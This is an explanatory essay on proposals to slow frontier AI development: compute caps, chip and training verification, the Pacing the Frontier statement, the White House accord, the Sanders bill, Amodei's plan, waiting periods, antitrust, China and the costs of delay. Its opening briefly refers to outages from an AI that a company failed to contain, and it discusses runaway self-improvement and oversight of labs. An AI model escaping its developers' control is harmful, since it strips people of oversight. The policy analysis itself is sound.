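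Baruch Fischhoff, who studies risk at Carnegie Mellon University, told John that Americans' trust in their government is far from guaranteed. People who distrust Washington may read a reassurance as a cover-up, while a warning may look like advertising to those who distrust AI companies. Standard Red Cross guidance is easier to accept because it was the same before the outages and people can follow it without believing either side about AI.

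On 21 November, Ron Lieber, a personal finance columnist for The New York Times, wrote about household plans for AI-related disasters and other digital failures. Palfrey, who has known Lieber since law school, described him as not prone to exaggeration or excessive worry. He thought the article had provoked a strong reaction and expected it to sell a lot of battery packs and paper road atlases.

One objection to this advice is that it favours people with spare money and storage space. Dan Jarvis, Britain's security minister, worded his appeal accordingly: "Those who can follow this advice should follow this advice." If those households can look after themselves for a few days, emergency services have more time for the others. That argument works only if the services reach the others, which individual stockpiles can't guarantee. British officials also suggest donating spare items and talking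 to neighbours about what they could share.

A more political objection is that preparing at home lets companies and governments avoid responsibility. On this view, people shouldn't have to buy generators because an AI company failed to contain its own product, and those who have stocked up may feel they have dealt with the problem. Palfrey has some sympathy with the first point. On 30 November, after buying a battery pack himself, he argued that most people never asked for this state of affairs, and that the public should set limits on what AI companies can do, with civil and criminal liability for harm.

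## The call to slow AI development

Jurkovic mainly calls for political action. He wants strict international rules that would allow time to assess the risks, and he wants readers to press their representatives for them. He also wants more people to work on AI safety. Neither Faisal nor RT en Español reported how long he thinks a slowdown should last, which companies it should cover or who should enforce it.

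Other people, including the heads of AI companies, have proposed answers to some of those questions since the summer. None of their proposals would do everything Jurkovic asks.

### What the rules would limit

Lawmakers usually decide which companies such rules cover by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union imposes extra duties from 10²⁵.

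That figure is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the running time. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, performs perhaps 400 trillion operations a second in training. A company running 100,000 of them for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, well over California's line. With 1,000 chips, it would need about eight years to reach the line, so a cap at that level would not affect universities or most businesses.

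A fixed cap gets weaker as methods improve. If researchers cut the operations needed to train a model by two-thirds each year, one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. The cap would also miss much of automated AI research, because agents can run thousands of small experiments that each stay well below it. Some of the newest proposals therefore restrict the use of AI to improve AI.

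### How rival states could check on each other

Chips are the easiest part of a slowdown to check. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Running and cooling 100,000 H100 chips takes roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes use. A data centre that size is hard to hide from satellites, but smuggled chips in smaller buildings are harder to find. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported chips to report their location.

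Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing, because a data center answering customers' questions looks much like one training a new model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The company would hand over its training records, and inspectors would rerun small pieces of the training to see whether the results matched the snapshots, though no two states have tried this.

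Limits on automated research would be the hardest to enforce, since the evidence is in a company's code and its staff's conversations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggested giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which bank supervisors sometimes have. This would be harder to arrange between countries than within one, because Chinese inspectors at Anthropic, or American inspectors at a Chinese laboratory, would have access to some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world.

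Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American plant in Utah. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. Software is closer to the second case, because a model is much easier to copy than a missile.

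The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* draws on that arms-control experience to call for a United Nations process to design checks that work when trust is low. The institute's staff want the process to begin before the next big jump in AI's abilities. Treaties of this kind have usually taken years to negotiate, which is a problem if Jurkovic is right about 2027.

### The proposals so far

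The idea had support inside AI companies before the letter. In June, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark proposed a global agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, frontier development (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July, employees of several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the tools would be used if slowing down ever became necessary.

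The employees were asking for the ability to slow AI development, and many hadn't decided whether anyone should use it, which helps explain why so many signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quoted a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10, 3 and 2 per cent of their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Nate Soares thought it far too soft, and wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse.

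In September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It sets out four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The accord doesn't slow AI development, though better auditing could make a later slowdown easier to enforce.

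The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the definitions would cover existing systems. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement his priority for the next Congress.

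Dario Amodei published the most detailed plan four days after Jurkovic's letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", which is cooler than what his own colleagues proposed in June, but he wants a law that slows companies down. Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, summarised its five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
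2. Government or licensed testers examine models and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Companies wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. At set levels of ability, regulators block training or deployment unless safety has improved to match.

Two international efforts are much vaguer. Faisal mentioned that around 400 scientists called in October for an international oversight body, but gave no details of its powers. The United Nations holds its second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, but the meeting can't bind governments.

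| Proposal | Who would have to obey | Effect on the pace of AI | How close to Jurkovic's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody yet | None until governments use the tools | International, but only preparation |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | None | Furthest away |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Companies under American law | A pause and a ban | Strict enough, but national |
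| Scientists' call | Unclear | Unclear | International, with few known details |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier companies under American law | Waits, and blocks on unsafe models | A partial slowdown; he wants talks with China separately |
| UN dialogue | Nobody | None | A place where talks could start |

The closest option would combine the legal force of the Sanders bill or Amodei's plan with an agreement extending it to China. "Pacing the Frontier" would help the United States and China enforce that agreement. Nobody has introduced this as a bill or a draft treaty.

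### How much time a waiting period would buy

Anthropic has begun a shorter version of Amodei's wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research into making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasted this with the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone, and attributed the difference to pressure from competitors and investors.

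Häggström was much ruder. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude would make AI unstoppable. Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days per generation would then give humanity 84 extra days, less than three months. Waits of 60 to 90 days would give 12 to 18 months.

Even those figures are too generous, as Häggström acknowledged, because they assume that research stops during the wait, when the company can in fact go on using its previous model. Suppose building the next generation takes 150 days with the old model's help and 120 with the new one's. During a 90-day wait, the company does 60 per cent of the work with the old model. It then does the remaining 40 per cent in 48 days with the new one, for a total of 138 days. The 90-day wait therefore delays the next generation by 18 days, and a 14-day wait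 would delay it by about three.

The 60-day wait would be more useful if AI research began to speed itself up, because it would allow at most about six rounds a year in which each new model helps to build the next. Amodei's proposal is therefore a reasonable way to slow the runaway loop that Jurkovic fears, but it would do little to slow AI development at today's pace. A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities".

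Anthropic has taken other steps that probably set it back more. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work and is moving over 100 more. That at least meets Jurkovic's wish for more people in the field.

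Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment. He doesn't think a pause in 2023 would have helped, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. That is a fair point about 2023, and it implies that a slowdown in 2027 would reduce the risk only if somebody used the time well.

### Whether the rules would serve the companies

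David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by making compliance too expensive for new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that the race is dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic is winning it, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. The timing of Anthropic's warnings has also raised suspicion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the company called for a pause in June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares.

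Amodei's plan would exempt companies far from the frontier, so it wouldn't burden small start-ups. The leading company would also reach each threshold first and have to wait there while its rivals caught up. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supported both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company seeking a lenient law would normally ask for the opposite on both.

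Regulatory capture could still happen later, when officials decide what counts as a threshold and who may inspect. METR, Jurkovic's employer, has an interest in who inspects, because Amodei named it as an example of the evaluators he wants inside every frontier company. Karpf's objection is a good argument for having elected governments write the rules, which is what Jurkovic asks for.

Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle for the companies, because competitors who agree to produce less can be breaking it. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' support for a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted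 for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The problem is limited to private deals, so companies wouldn't be conspiring if they obeyed an order from Congress that made all of them wait 60 days.

### Rivalry, between companies and with China

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. A company that stops alone loses customers and makes the world hardly any safer, but if they all continue, they all face the danger. So each has a reason to continue, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped. Outside checks can change this, because a company that can see its rivals stopping loses less by stopping too.

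Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop even if its rivals don't, and raise the alarm. Supporters call this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The position is morally simple, but its effect depends on whether the alarm persuades anyone. If it doesn't, the less careful companies take the lead.

The same argument is also made about competition with China. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that American controls on chip exports are part of the reason they now lead in computing power. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up roughly a tenth to a quarter of that lead, and a year-long halt by the United States alone could use up all of it.

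This is a strong objection to a long American pause but a weaker one to Jurkovic's request, because he asks for international rules. China might agree to some. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

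Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, and Beijing may not accept both. If China's government believes the real aim is to keep it behind, it has little reason to let inspectors in. But if Washington were willing to relax some of the controls, it could offer that in return for inspections. Nobody knows yet whether China would sign an agreement, and an essay and a hotline are weak evidence that it would.

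### The benefits a slowdown would postpone

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes any slowdown. "Run as fast as you can," he told a conference in September, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang has a financial interest because Nvidia sells AI chips, but that doesn't make his argument wrong, since a slowdown could delay medical cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

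Suppose that AI will one day prevent 10 million deaths a year, and that a slowdown delays this by a year, so 10 million more people die. With 8.3 billion people in the world, the slowdown would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Someone who thinks that chance is near Jurkovic's 50 per cent will find the slowdown easy to accept, but someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent should reject it, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose.

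Existing AI would also stay in use. Hospitals could keep their current tools, and researchers could keep using today's models to work on new drugs. A slowdown would delay discoveries that need a stronger model, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

### Whether contacting a representative does anything

Political scientists have tested whether contacting legislators changes their support for real bills. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan 2009) studied a campaign whose supporters emailed randomly selected New Hampshire legislators about a workplace smoking ban. The emails raised support for the bill by about 20 percentage points. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole 2015) reports a similar experiment in Michigan, where phone calls about a bill against school bullying had an effect of about 12 points.

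Those surprisingly large effects probably overstate what a reader could achieve on AI. State legislators get much less mail than members of Congress, and neither bill attracted the money and attention that AI does. The experiments also measured the effect of organised campaigns rather than single messages. No comparable experiment on AI legislation has turned up.

The timing is fairly good. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need the signature of Trump, who has resisted new safety rules. State legislators are also worth contacting, because states have led on AI regulation so far. Readers outside the US can ask their government what it will propose at the UN meeting in May.

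A specific question is harder to dismiss than a general worry. A reader could ask whether their representative would vote to let independent testers block an unsafe model, or to make companies wait before using a new model to build the next. Someone who wants AI development to stop entirely could ask about the Sanders bill instead. Either message should mention that the sender lives in the district.

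A message to a legislator should also be in the writer's own words, and a phone call or a visit may be better. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, sent more than 7,000 state legislators emails written by either students or an AI model. The legislators answered the AI-written emails almost as often as the students' emails. If legislators' offices come to distrust email, a constituent who visits in person will be much harder to ignore.
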